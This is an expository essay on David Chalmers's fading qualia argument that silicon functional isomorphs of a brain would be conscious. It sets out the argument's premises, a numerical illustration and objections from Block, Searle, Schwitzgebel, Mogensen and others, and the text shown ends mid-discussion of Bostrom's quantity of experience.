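# The fading qualia argument for organizational invariance

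## The question the argument is meant to settle

The fading qualia argument is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind about what a thing must be like to have conscious experience. David Chalmers gave it its standard form in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) and presented it again in his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996). It concerns a person whose neurons are replaced, one at a time, with silicon chips that do the same work. Chalmers concludes that the person's experience would very probably not dim or vanish during the replacement. If he is right, consciousness depends on how the parts of a brain affect one another, and the material of those parts matters only insofar as it helps them do so.

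Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. The argument does not require them to be objects that a person has in addition to seeing and hurting. In the course notes *Functionalism and qualia*, Speaks treats talk of qualia as a loose way of talking about mental states that there is something it is like to be in. The phrase "something it is like" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth adopts it as a baseline definition of consciousness, with the example that it probably feels like something to be a bat but probably not to be a stone.

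Chalmers starts from an assumption that most parties share, that experience depends on physical processes in some lawful way. Physicalists and dualists disagree about how strong the dependence is. Experience may be nothing over and above the physical process, or a separate law of nature, as contingent as the law of gravity, may tie the two together. The fading qualia argument is instead about which physical properties experience depends on, so a physicalist and a dualist could both accept it. The candidates include the brain's biochemistry, quantum effects inside it, and the pattern of cause and effect among its parts.

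### Organization apart from material

Chalmers calls the pattern of cause and effect in a system its functional organization. He defines it by the number of components, the number of possible states for each component, and a set of rules, and he leaves everything else about the components open. The rules determine how the state of each component depends on the earlier states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on those states.

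A toy system with three parts is enough to show the idea. Each part is either on or off, and time passes in ticks. The input is a lamp that is either lit or unlit, and the output is a lever that moves whenever part B is on.

| Part | On at the next tick if, at this tick, | In a version built from cells | In a version built from chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the lamp is shining | a light-sensitive cell | a light sensor |
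| B | A is on and C is off | a cell that A excites and C inhibits | a logic gate with inputs from A and C |
| C | B is on | a cell that B excites | a memory element that copies B |

If every part is off at the start and the lamp keeps shining, B comes on at the second tick and then alternates between two ticks on and two ticks off, and the lever jerks back and forth in a steady rhythm. In the first version "on" means a cell is firing, and in the second it means a voltage is high. The rules in the second column are true of both versions, so the two have the same functional organization even though they have no material in common.

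Two systems can go through the same sequence of states without having the same organization. Three bulbs on a timer could flash in the same rhythm as A, B and C, but if someone covered the lamp, the bulbs would keep flashing, whereas the toy system would come to rest. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, a 1978 attack on the theory that mental states are functional states, Ned Block makes the general point that a system's organization at a given time includes what it would have done with a different input or from a different starting state. A recording of a brain's activity would therefore not share the brain's organization.

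Any real system has many organizations at once, because one can divide it into larger or smaller parts. If a brain is divided only into its two hemispheres, it shares its organization with many uninteresting two-part systems. Chalmers therefore chooses a level of detail fine enough to determine what the system can do and what it would do in different circumstances. For a brain, he thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough, though a coarser level might be too. He also requires the two systems to be in corresponding states when they are compared, because a sleeping twin could have the same neural wiring as a waking one without sharing the waking twin's experiences.

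Two systems that meet both requirements are functional isomorphs. Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance is the claim that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences. The fading qualia argument supports part of this claim, that the isomorph would have experience at all. Chalmers relies on a companion argument to show that the isomorph's experiences would also match the original's, so that red, for example, would look the same to both.

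The principle covers only isomorphs, so it does not apply to a machine that acts like a person but is organized differently inside. It is also conditional, as the philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025). Perhaps only neurons and the cells that accompany them can realize the brain's organization under the actual laws of nature. The principle could still be true in that case, but it would have no implications for silicon, because silicon isomorphs would be impossible.

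### The biological view and the cases that seem to support it

Many people reject the principle because they hold some form of the biological view, on which consciousness needs living or neural material, so the right organization is not enough. The best-known comparison for this view comes from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle saw no more reason to expect a mind from a computer simulation of the brain than to expect milk from a simulation of lactation or sugar from a simulation of photosynthesis. He was writing mainly about understanding what words mean, and he allowed that Martians with a different brain chemistry might have minds too, provided their chemistry had the same causal powers as ours. But he denied that running the right program could ever be enough by itself.

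Seth defends a more recent version, on which only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them, and he allows that life need not be carbon-based. There are many other versions, which Bradford Saad (2024) sorts in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* by how closely they tie experience to biology. Some philosophers identify each experience with a biological state. Others hold that an experience is distinct from the biological state that grounds it or is connected to it by a law of nature. On hybrid views, the basis of experience is only partly biological. Saad proposes a thesis that does not depend on which of these views is right. This thesis, the biological requirement, says that having experiences requires having biological states, at least under the laws of our world. A silicon isomorph of a person has no biological states. If Saad's thesis is true,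 the isomorph would therefore have no experiences, even though it would walk, talk and complain of headaches exactly as the person does.

Philosophers call this supposed case absent qualia, and Block gave the most famous example. He first imagined a body that looks human on the outside but has a hollow skull. Inside the skull, the sensory nerves light a bank of lamps, a set of buttons drives the motor nerves, and a crowd of little men watch the lamps and press the buttons. Each man has a single instruction. For example, one man waits until a card on the wall shows the letter G and lamp 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together the instructions make up a machine table, which lists the output and next state for every combination of current state and input. This table describes an actual person. Block then replaced the little men with the population of China, then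 about a billion people, each with a two-way radio, and replaced the card with satellites. The country runs the body for an hour. Block found it doubtful on its face that there would be anything it is like to be this system. If the system can be in the table state that supposedly *is* pain without feeling pain, then pain is not that table state.

In Searle's example, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book to open and shut valves in a network of water pipes. Each connection in the network corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons, in a Chinese speaker's brain. Questions in Chinese go in at one end and sensible answers come out at the other. Searle thought it absurd to say that the pipes, or the man and the pipes together, understand Chinese. Chalmers counts this system among the outlandish ones that people naturally regard as lacking experience.

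Block's original story does not quite test organizational invariance. His citizens carry out lines of a table for a whole person rather than doing the work of individual neurons, so the system's internal organization need not match a brain's at the level of detail Chalmers requires. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) also discusses Paul and Patricia Churchland's objection that such a table would need 10 to the power of 30 million little men or more to capture the complexity of a mind. In the version that bears on the principle, one person stands in for each neuron and signals to the others just when that neuron would fire. This needs only about 100 billion people, based on Chalmers's figure for the neurons in a brain, or roughly twelve times the earth's present population. Anyone who accepts the principle has to say that this crowd, properly organized, would have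 the experiences of the person whose brain it copies.

### Why intuition does not settle the matter

Most people find it hard to believe that an organized population of people or a set of water pipes could be conscious. Chalmers accepts that the idea is counterintuitive but thinks this gives little reason to reject it. It seems just as strange that 100 billion suitably organized neurons should give rise to the taste of coffee or the sting of a burn, yet they do. He sees no obvious reason why the population or the pipes could not also give rise to experience.

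Block had anticipated the reply and agreed that no physical mechanism looks like a plausible seat of qualia, "least of all a brain". But people know that they have both brains and qualia, and this knowledge overrides any doubt that the brain's appearance might raise. Nobody has comparable knowledge about the radio-linked population. In Block's view, its winces and screams don't provide that knowledge, because the best explanation for them is that someone designed the system to imitate human ones.

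Block is right that the two cases differ in what we know about them, but this does not make intuition a better guide to the second case than to the first. A sense of absurdity that would have misled us about brains, had we not known better, is weak evidence about populations. Block also appealed to a rule that we should not accept a doctrine with an absurd consequence when we have no independent reason to believe the consequence, no way to explain the absurdity away, and no good reason to believe the doctrine. An independent reason to think that isomorphs are conscious would change the verdict, and the fading qualia argument is an attempt to provide one.

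Experiments seem unlikely to settle the question. By definition, a silicon isomorph would answer every question about its experience just as the original person would, whether or not it had any experience. Each side is left with its own intuitions and little that could persuade the other. Chalmers set out to resolve this disagreement with the fading qualia argument.

### Possible without contradiction, possible under the laws of nature

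Much of the older dispute about absent qualia depends on what "possible" means. A state of affairs is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and nomologically possible if the actual laws of nature allow it. A faster-than-light signal, for example, is logically possible but, according to relativity, nomologically impossible.

Chalmers grants that absent qualia are at least intelligible, and he is willing to count them as logically possible. We can describe a being that is organized exactly like a person but lacks all experience, and the description does not seem to contradict itself. He thinks this may be enough to refute the strongest forms of functionalism, which identify experiences with functional states or make the link between them a matter of definition. But he denies that the laws of nature allow such a being. The coherence of the description is no objection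 to that claim, just as the coherence of a universe without relativity does not refute Einstein.

The same restriction limits what Chalmers can establish. If his argument succeeds, it shows that the right organization brings experience with it as a matter of natural law. He calls this position nonreductive functionalism, and it leaves open whether experience is anything over and above organization. For practical purposes, this weaker claim is the one that matters. Saad observes that when people ask whether anyone could build a conscious machine, they are asking what the laws of this world permit.

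The laws that connect matter with experience are unknown, so Chalmers cannot check directly whether they allow absent qualia. Instead, he supposes that they do, works out what else they would then have to allow in a brain that is partly neurons and partly silicon, and asks whether anyone should believe it. He does not offer the result as a proof. A defender of the biological view can keep it by accepting the odd consequences, though Chalmers thinks they are harder to accept than most people expect.

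The argument has to persuade readers who are undecided about whether silicon with the right organization would be conscious. Convinced functionalists do not need it, and convinced opponents may be willing to accept the consequences of rejecting its conclusion. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses the argument's audience early in his critique, *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), because an undecided reader has no obvious reason to trust what a partly silicon subject reports about its own experience. Chalmers credits Pylyshyn, Savitt, Cuda and Searle with earlier discussions of the replacement scenario, published between 1980 and 1992.

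## The argument step by step

Chalmers argues by reductio ad absurdum. He supposes that absent qualia are nomologically possible, a view he rejects, and derives something hard to believe from it. He imagines a functional isomorph of a person, called Robot, that lacks experience because its brain consists of silicon chips. The argument would work the same way for any other material that supposedly could not support experience.

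### From a person to Robot

Chalmers places a long series of intermediate cases between an ordinary person and Robot. In the first, a chip replaces a single neuron. The neuron exchanged electrical signals and chemicals with its neighbors, so the chip needs converters on both sides. Incoming converters turn whatever arrives into a digital signal, the chip computes what the neuron would have done, and outgoing converters turn the result back into electrical and chemical output. Chalmers adds in *The Conscious Mind* that the chip can compute the result in any way, such as by simulating the processes inside the neuron or looking up the output in a stored table, as long as every input leads to the output the neuron would have given. The neighboring neurons then receive exactly what the original neuron would have sent, so they behave as before.

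In the next case, a second chip replaces a neuron next to the first one. The two chips don't need to exchange chemicals, so an ordinary digital connection replaces the converters between them. As the patch of silicon grows, converters remain only where it borders living tissue and where the brain meets the body. In the last case, chips have replaced every neuron and any other cells that contribute to the brain's functional organization, which may include the glial cells that surround and support neurons. The result is a copy of Robot, in a body that still takes in sights and sounds and moves as it did before.

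Every system in the series is a functional isomorph of the original person. The series has about a hundred billion steps, one for each neuron, and the steps could be smaller if chips replaced parts of neurons. The argument works equally well whether the series is one patient going through a long operation or a row of separate individuals, each with one more chip than the last. It therefore does not depend on whether the patient would survive as the same person or could remember how things looked at an earlier stage.

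Chalmers imagines each of these systems in the same situation at a basketball game. The fans are shouting, the air smells of junk food, and the players wear bright red and yellow uniforms. The original person experiences all this vividly and also has a throbbing headache. Robot cheers at the same moments and complains about its head in the same words, but by assumption it experiences nothing. Chalmers then asks what the systems in between experience.

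If Robot experiences nothing, then experience must either vanish at a single replacement or fade before it disappears. If it fades, a subject somewhere near the middle, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has experience that is much fainter but not gone. Experience might fade in several ways, but in Chalmers's illustration Joe sees the red uniforms as pale pink, hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble, and feels the headache as the mildest twinge. He still exclaims about the bright uniforms and grumbles about the noise, because he is a functional isomorph of someone who does.

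### The six premises

Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, condenses the argument into two premises. If absent qualia are possible, then fading qualia, meaning cases like Joe's, are possible too. But fading qualia are not possible. It follows that absent qualia are not possible either. This version is valid, but it hides several assumptions that a critic might want to reject separately. A longer version brings them out. It begins with the supposition that Robot is nomologically possible, and it has six premises:

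1. *Series premise.* If Robot is possible, small replacements lead from a person to Robot through functional isomorphs.
2. *No-jump premise.* Experience does not go from rich to nothing in one tiny replacement.
3. *Degraded-middle step.* If there is no such jump, then somewhere in the series there is a subject like Joe, who is still conscious but whose experience is much poorer than the original person's.
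4. *Same-judgment premise.* Joe judges his experience to be just what the original person judges it to be.
5. *Rationality premise.* Joe is a rational subject whose powers of judgment are not impaired.
6. *Coherence premise.* Rational, unimpaired conscious subjects are not systematically wrong about their own experience.

Suppose that Robot is possible. By the series premise, a chain of isomorphs connects the person to Robot. The person's experience is rich and Robot has none, and by the no-jump premise no single replacement accounts for the whole difference. So by the degraded-middle step, Joe is somewhere along the chain, with experience that is dim and muffled. The original person judges, correctly, that the uniforms look bright and the crowd sounds loud. By the same-judgment premise, Joe makes the same judgments about himself, and nearly all of them are wrong. But Joe is rational and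 unimpaired, so by the coherence premise he cannot be wrong about so much. This is a contradiction, so if the six premises are true, Robot is not possible, and any silicon isomorph of a conscious person would have experience.

The degraded-middle step is an inference that a critic can reject while accepting that there is no jump, for example by holding that it is indeterminate whether the halfway systems are conscious at all. Chalmers needs the coherence premise to hold, or very probably hold, for any rational conscious subject the laws of nature allow. It is not enough that the premise is true of every actual person, because nobody has ever built Joe, and he might be an exception.

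### An example with numbers

Some invented numbers make it easier to see where Joe comes from. Suppose that the replacement takes place in ten equal stages of about ten billion neurons each. Suppose also that vividness has a scale on which the original person's experience scores 100 and a complete lack of experience scores 0. Someone who doubts that silicon can support experience might propose the following schedule:

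| Stage | Neurons replaced | Actual vividness | Reported vividness | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 98 | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 20% | 93 | 100 | 7 |
| 3 | 30% | 85 | 100 | 15 |
| 4 | 40% | 72 | 100 | 28 |
| 5 | 50% | 55 | 100 | 45 |
| 6 | 60% | 38 | 100 | 62 |
| 7 | 70% | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| 8 | 80% | 8 | 100 | 92 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | 100 | nobody to be wrong |
| 10 | all | 0 | 100 | nobody to be wrong |

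The reports never change, because every system in the table is a functional isomorph of the person at stage 0. Stages 1 and 2 cause no difficulty, since ordinary people may well misjudge the vividness of their experience by a few points. The reports at stages 9 and 10 are false, but Chalmers is willing to accept this because in a sense there is nobody inside to be mistaken. The difficulty arises at the stages in between. It is greatest at stage 8, where someone with almost no experience left is as sure as ever that the uniforms are dazzling, but stage 5 or 6 would serve the argument just as well, since it needs only one system that is clearly conscious and badly wrong about its experience.

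A critic might try to avoid this by supposing that vividness stays at 100 up to stage 5 and is 0 at stage 6. But about ten billion replacements separate those two stages. Either vividness passes through intermediate values during those replacements, in which case one of the systems between the two stages is Joe, or it drops from 100 to 0 at a single replacement, which the no-jump premise rules out.

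If no single replacement lowers vividness by more than 10 points, at least one system in the series must score between 45 and 55, because a series that starts at 100 and ends at 0 could skip that band only by dropping more than 10 points at once. With a smaller limit on the drop, some system must score even closer to 50. In the table's schedule, vividness falls fastest between stages 6 and 7. Even there, if the decline were spread evenly, each neuron replaced would lower vividness by less than two billionths of a point.

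In this reasoning, vividness is a single quantity with a definite value for every system. Joe's experience might instead stay bright but lose detail, which would complicate the scale without removing the problem. The assumption of a definite value matters more, because the reply from indeterminacy is that some systems have no such value.

### Whether experience could vanish in one step

Chalmers gives two main reasons for the no-jump premise. First, if replacing one neuron could eliminate a whole field of experience, the laws connecting brains with experience would contain a discontinuity. In every fundamental law known so far, he says, one magnitude depends continuously on another. Second, any particular point for the jump would be arbitrary, whether it came when half the neurons were left or a quarter. If the steps were smaller, exchanging a few molecules within one neuron might make the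 difference between vividly experiencing a basketball game and experiencing nothing. The first reason is stronger, because physics already contains constants whose values nobody can explain, so arbitrariness alone proves little.

In his 1995 article, Chalmers also pointed out that someone could switch back and forth between the crucial neuron and its chip, making a field of experience disappear and reappear at will. Mogensen doubts that this is as bizarre as it sounds. Some researchers take seriously the hypothesis that ordinary experience consists of discrete frames with gaps between them. People would not notice the gaps, because no conscious subject would be present during them. This reply makes the disappearance and return of experience somewhat less strange, but it does not explain how one neuron could make so large a difference.

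Small causes sometimes have large effects, as when a slight push sends a boulder down a hillside. Chalmers answers that in such cases the large effect still depends continuously on the small cause, so there are intermediate cases with intermediate results. The sensitivity generally builds up from many gradual dependencies, and no combination of continuous dependencies produces a discontinuous one. If experience behaved like this, the result would be fading qualia.

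Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, think that this answer is too quick. They agree that a continuous law rules out abrupt changes in a system's behavior from one instant to the next. But a description of a system is often concerned with its stable fixed points, the states near which it settles and spends most of its time. These can change abruptly when something at a lower level changes by a tiny amount. Their example uses a measure H of how vivid someone's experience is, and a number L that corresponds to how many neurons are active. L can be negative, so it must be a rescaled count. On the biological view a chip does not count as an active neuron, and each replacement lowers L a little. Vividness then changes over time according to the equation

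dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

Vividness stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at H = 0 and wherever L + H² − H⁴ = 0, so that H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L)) / 2. For L between −1/4 and 0, the plus sign gives a stable level, to which H returns after a small disturbance, and the minus sign gives an unstable level, from which H moves away. As L falls, the two levels approach each other, and they meet at L = −1/4, where H² = 1/2 and H is about 0.71. Below that value of L, the only solution is H = 0, so vividness can settle only at zero.

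| L | Highest level at which vividness can settle |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.10 | 0.94 |
| −0.20 | 0.85 |
| −0.24 | 0.77 |
| just above −0.25 | just above 0.71 |
| below −0.25 | 0 |

Someone's experience could therefore be stable at a level just above 0.71, and losing one more neuron could leave zero as the only stable level, a drop that Sebastián and Martínez describe as falling off a cliff.

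Mogensen also rejects Chalmers's argument but does not think this objection succeeds. Sebastián and Martínez warn against assuming that vividness does not obey an equation of this kind, but they give no reason to believe that it does. Even in their model, H passes through every value as it falls from 0.71 to zero, and we cannot tell how fast it falls without further assumptions. The abrupt change is in the stability of certain levels of vividness, and stability is arguably not a magnitude, so Chalmers's claim about magnitudes still holds. Supposing that only stable vividness counts as experience would not help, because any value of H above zero already means that there is some experience.

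The equation supports Mogensen about speed. If L is below the threshold by a small ε, H falls at a rate of only about 0.71ε as it passes 0.71, and it takes roughly π/√ε units of the model's time to leave that region. If one neuron changes L by a hundred-billionth, the delay is on the order of a million units. H then falls much faster, from 0.6 to 0.1 in about fifteen units. If the units were very short, a subject with middling vividness might not last long enough to make any judgment about it. So a continuous fall does not guarantee that there is ever a Joe who can be wrong about his experience.

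The stable levels are a greater problem for the objection. A person who starts at L = 2 has a vividness of 1.41, which has settled to half that value by the time L is just above the threshold. This person would still report full vividness, and so is a good candidate for Joe. The loss is smaller for people who start closer to the threshold, but the equation doesn't determine where they start. Sebastián and Martínez do show that continuous laws need not give a lasting case at every level of vividness. To defend a jump from rich experience to nothing, they would also need evidence that vividness behaves this way and that it stays high until just before the jump.

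### Why the argument is not about heaps

Chalmers's argument can look like a sorites argument because it moves from a person to Robot in billions of tiny steps, but it is not one. The sorites is an ancient puzzle about heaps. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. Each step seems plausible, but the conclusion is absurd. In a sorites argument about replacement, the premises would be that the original person is conscious and that a conscious system stays conscious when a chip replaces one of its neurons, and the conclusion would be that Robot is conscious. That argument would be no more reliable than the one about sand.

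Chalmers rules out only large sudden changes, from rich experience to none. As Mogensen observes, this seems to leave room for a single replacement to end consciousness when experience is already very faint. In the numerical example, the last trace of experience disappears somewhere between stages 8 and 9. The no-jump premise allows this because the final drop can be arbitrarily small.

The two arguments also differ in how they use the middle of the series. The sorites paradox depends on ignoring the borderline piles in the middle, which nobody finds objectionable. Chalmers accepts that experience could form a continuum, but he objects to the halfway subject, Joe, because Joe would be rational and yet wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. If that kind of error were unremarkable, the argument would fail, however small the steps were. Vagueness may still cause trouble for the degraded-middle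 step, as Mogensen argues, but Chalmers is right that his argument is not a sorites.

### How strong the conclusion is and what it covers

Chalmers calls this a plausibility argument for a claim about natural law. In his view, an opponent's only tenable options are to accept that someone like Joe is possible, or to accept that experience can disappear suddenly, along with the break in the laws of nature that comes with it. He compares the thought experiment to Schrödinger's cat, the imaginary animal whose life depends on a single quantum event. Every interpretation of quantum mechanics has to account for the cat, and some accounts are easier to believe than others, though the cat does not prove any interpretation right.

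The six premises in the numbered version together entail the conclusion, so the chance that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the chances that each premise is false. A reader who gives each premise a 5 percent chance of being false should therefore give the conclusion at least a 70 percent chance of being true. If the reader later decides that one premise has only a 50 percent chance of being true, that minimum falls to 25 percent. The reader might have other reasons to believe the conclusion, but the argument would no longer provide much support.

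The conclusion also depends on isomorphs being possible. Mogensen cites Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, who argue that the laws of nature rule out non-biological functional isomorphs of a brain. Chalmers replies that the case for the principle would be unaffected even if silicon isomorphs were impossible, for example because no computation could reproduce what a neuron does. Searle once raised the possibility that a patient whose neurons were replaced with silicon would slowly become paralyzed. Chalmers replies that such a patient would not be an isomorph, so the principle would not apply. Purely technological obstacles do not affect the argument, because Chalmers is asking what experience an isomorph would have if one existed.

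A more awkward possibility for Chalmers is that a brain of neurons and a brain of silicon could both exist but no mixture of the two could work. For example, there might be no room beside each chip for converters and the chemicals they release. The series premise would then be false, even though Robot was possible. Chalmers answers that the systems need to be isomorphic for only a few seconds, so a small store of chemicals would be enough. One could also imagine enlarging the whole brain to make room, he says. He adds that gradual replacement must be possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold only for those pairs.

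The practical replies are reasonable, but the charge of arbitrariness is weaker. If only biological parts could gradually replace neurons, the principle would hold for exactly the pairs that a defender of the biological view would expect, so the dividing line would not look arbitrary to that defender.

Because the principle covers only isomorphs, the argument does not directly apply to computers organized unlike a brain. Strictly, the principle is even compatible with the idea that only one person's exact organization gives rise to experience. Chalmers briefly suggests that a similar argument could cover more systems by changing a person's organization little by little while the person remained rational and kept mostly the same beliefs about their experience. This would at most extend the conclusion to systems organized similarly to a conscious being.

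### Whether the isomorph's experience would be the same

The fading qualia argument shows at best that Robot has some experience, not that red things look red to Robot. Chalmers cannot show the latter by repeating the argument with a series that runs from a person who sees red to an isomorph who sees blue, because nobody in that series is like Joe, who is badly wrong about his own experience. The subjects in the middle might see some color between red and blue, but they do experience an intense color when they report one, and two shades do look different to them when they report a difference.

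Chalmers therefore adds the dancing qualia argument. Suppose that an isomorph sees blue where the original person sees red, and that the series of systems between them is divided into tenths. Ten unnoticeable changes are not enough to get from red to blue, so at least two neighboring systems must have noticeably different experiences even though they differ in no more than a tenth of the brain. Chalmers imagines that he is one of them and calls the other Bill. Surgeons build a silicon copy of the part of Bill's brain that differs from his own, install it in his head as a backup circuit, and add a switch that puts either the original circuit or the backup in control. When someone flips the switch, Chalmers becomes almost exactly like Bill, and his experience of the apple on his desk changes from red to blue. If someone flips it repeatedly, the colors dance back and forth. Yet the two circuits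 perform the same function, so his functional organization stays the same, and he does not jump, exclaim or form the belief that anything has changed. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that a rational, fully attentive person could miss such a change. He concludes that isomorphs have the same kind of experience, not just some experience.

In his 1995 article and his 1996 book, Chalmers considered the dancing qualia argument the stronger of the two. It also works against absent qualia, if the switch changes experience from vivid to dim instead of from red to blue. He thought that an opponent might bring themselves to accept the case of Joe, but would find it far harder to accept a sudden, striking change that its subject could not notice. Even then, he acknowledged that the dancing qualia argument leaves more loopholes. Nobody can swap circuits between two brains that run at very different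 speeds, so the argument does not rule out that a difference in speed alone could alter experience. Nor does it rule out a very slight shift, such as from dark red to a slightly darker red, because a person might fail to notice such a switch anyway. Chalmers thought that none of these loopholes led to an attractive position. Mogensen reports, however, that by 2010 Chalmers regarded the fading qualia argument as the stronger one.

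## What experience would be like halfway through

Joe has to be conscious, and his experience has to be much poorer than the original person's. It could become poorer in at least four ways. Its qualities could become duller, the distinctions between them could disappear, he could lose one sense after another, or he could have less experience of exactly the same quality. Some ways of becoming poorer might not make Joe wrong about anything. Chalmers combines a few ways in his description of Joe, and he adds that red experience could probably turn into no experience in other ways that nobody can conceive.

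### Duller qualities

Besides the uniforms that look pale pink to Joe, Chalmers considers very faint reds and yellows, and colors that have darkened almost to black.

Schwitzgebel objects in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* that it is more natural to think of pink as a different experience from red than as a lesser one. Someone looking at a pale pink wall experiences color just as much as someone looking at a red one. Black is also an experience. A person in an unlit room sees black, but they have no visual experience at all of the space behind their head. A series that ran from red through pink to white, or from red through maroon to black, would therefore end with someone who sees white or black and would never reach Robot. Schwitzgebel does not press the point, because he thinks it is difficult or impossible to imagine consciousness that is only barely present.

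If Joe's pink is a different color experience, his case starts to resemble that of the isomorph who sees blue where the original person sees red, and Chalmers does not accuse that isomorph of any error. In a note to *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers suggests reading "I am having a red experience" as roughly "I am having the sort of experience that red objects usually cause." On this reading, a Joe who has always seen pink when he looks at red things is right to call his experience red. Chalmers allows the series to be a row of separate individuals, so Joe could have had his chips since birth. This defense would be weaker for a patient in the middle of an operation, to whom red things looked red last week.

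Chalmers can answer that Joe, unlike the isomorph who sees blue, is wrong about how intense his experience is. Joe calls the uniforms dazzling when they look dull to him. But suppose everything Joe experiences has faded in the same proportion. The uniforms still look brighter than the floor, and the crowd still sounds louder than the squeak of the players' shoes, so Joe is right whenever he compares his present experiences with one another. He is wrong only if there is an absolute scale of intensity on which his brightest experience falls short of the original person's. It is hard to say what would fix such a scale for colors. Pain is a better example for Chalmers, because how much a headache hurts does not seem to depend on how much anything else hurts. If Joe complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a mild twinge, he seems badly wrong.

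### Fewer distinctions

Chalmers also supposes that many shades of red look the same to Joe, although Joe claims to experience subtle differences among them. This is a clearer error than a mistake about brightness, because when Joe says that two patches of color look different, he is comparing two of his own experiences at the same moment. If those experiences are alike, he is wrong, regardless of whether he shares a scale of intensity with other people, what he means by "red", or how things looked to him last week.

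Suppose someone lays out ten cards in ten shades of red, and all 45 pairs look different to the original person. In Joe's experience, the five lightest shades have merged into one and the five darkest into another. He says all 45 pairs look different, but 20 of them look the same to him. He would still sort the cards perfectly, because his visual system responds to the different wavelengths as well as ever and guides his hands. A test of his color vision would not reveal the mistake.

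Chalmers thinks that distinctions must disappear somewhere in the series before experience does, since if they all remained and then vanished together, their disappearance would be sudden. This doesn't follow, because the differences between shades could shrink gradually. Two reds that differ by 10 units in the original person's experience might differ by 5 units in someone whose experience has faded to half, by 1 unit when it has faded to a tenth, and by nothing only when no experience is left. All the distinctions would then last to the end and vanish together without any sudden change.

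A defender of the biological view could use this picture to argue that Joe makes no firm error for much of the series. It would help less near the end. Chalmers notes in his discussion of dancing qualia that two experiences can differ by so little that their subject cannot tell whether they differ, as may happen when someone looks at a wide expanse of paint that varies slightly in shade. If ordinary people overlook differences of less than 1 unit, then a subject whose experience has faded to a twentieth would call two reds obviously different when they differed by only half a unit. He would be right that there was a difference but wrong about its size, which again raises the question of an absolute scale. The merged cards show more clearly that Joe is wrong, but nothing in the series guarantees that shades would merge.

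### One sense at a time

In Chalmers's series, the silicon forms a growing patch in Joe's brain, so his experience might fade unevenly rather than dim all over, as it might if the surgeons replaced neurons at random. If they started at the back of the head, in the occipital lobe, which handles vision, and followed the visual pathways, they could replace the whole visual system before they touched the neurons for hearing. Mogensen considers a series of this kind, in which chips first replace all the neurons that encode visual information and no others.

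In this scenario, Joe is at the basketball game with such a brain. He still has all the neurons he uses to hear, smell, think and speak. They receive the usual signals from the chips, so he follows the ball, reads the scoreboard and correctly says that the uniforms are red and yellow. He also says that they look vivid to him. If visual experience requires visual neurons, this is false, because he has no visual experience at all, not even of darkness or a gray fog. He still hears the roar of the crowd at full volume, and his head throbs as badly as ever.

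Mogensen points out that when someone goes blind after damage to the visual cortex, visual information is ordinarily missing from the activity that coordinates the senses across the brain. In Joe's brain, that information is still available to everything that would normally use it. Joe is more like people with Anton syndrome, who have this kind of blindness but insist that they can see. Mogensen thinks Chalmers needs to explain why Joe's unnoticed blindness is so much harder to accept than a condition that actually exists. Chalmers answers that people who deny their blindness are no longer fully rational and tend to make things up, whereas Joe describes the game accurately and reasons as well as anyone.

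Schwitzgebel offers a deliberately crude model of how Joe's mistake could arise. In it, people introspect using a module that sends query signals to other parts of the brain and forms a judgment from the signals that come back. Joe's module is still biological, but his occipital lobe is silicon. When the module sends a query about red experience, it gets back exactly the signal that a living occipital lobe would have sent, so Joe judges that he is having a red experience. In the 2022 version of *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, the chips replace a region that normally supports the feeling of thirst, and the subject concludes after careful introspection that he is as thirsty as ever. The model makes Joe's mistake easier to understand, but he is still wrong about his entire visual field.

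In one respect, this case is worse for the biological view than a general dimming. Joe is plainly conscious, so nobody can excuse his mistake by saying he barely is. He also still has some vivid experiences. When he says that the uniforms look as vivid as the crowd sounds loud, he is comparing an experience he lacks with one he has, so we can show that he is wrong without appealing to the original person's experience.

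The case also doesn't depend on how Joe's sight disappeared. It may have faded, vanished when a chip replaced one particular neuron, or gone through a period when it was indeterminate whether he had any visual experience. Once his whole visual system is silicon, he is conscious and has no visual experience, but believes he has plenty. The biological view would therefore still imply that a subject like Joe is possible, even if it allowed a sudden loss within one sense.

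If the surgeons went on to replace the neurons for hearing and then those for smell, more and more of his beliefs about his own experience would be false. Eventually the headache might be the only experience he still had, and he would be wrong in believing he had any others.

All of this assumes that chips in the visual system would remove visual experience and leave the other senses alone. Searle describes a case that fits this assumption well, in which a patient's area of conscious experience shrinks and he realizes that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers argues that this is impossible because an isomorph's beliefs could not change in this way. Mogensen rejects the assumption because he thinks that experience may belong to a pattern of activity across the whole brain, in which case Joe could not lose one sense and keep the others. But someone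 who thinks that each sense has its own biological basis in its own part of the brain will find it hard to deny that Joe is completely wrong about what he sees.

### Less experience of the same quality

In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) describes a form of fading that would not make Joe wrong. He asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or only one, and argues that they have two. If they had only one, copying a brain in severe pain would not add to the pain in the world, and torture might be harmless if an exact copy of the victim's brain state already existed elsewhere. And if the universe is infinite and every possible human brain state occurs somewhere in it, nobody could ever cause any pain. Bostrom concludes that experience has a quantity as well as a quality, so two identical headaches are twice as much pain as one,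 although neither hurts more than the other.

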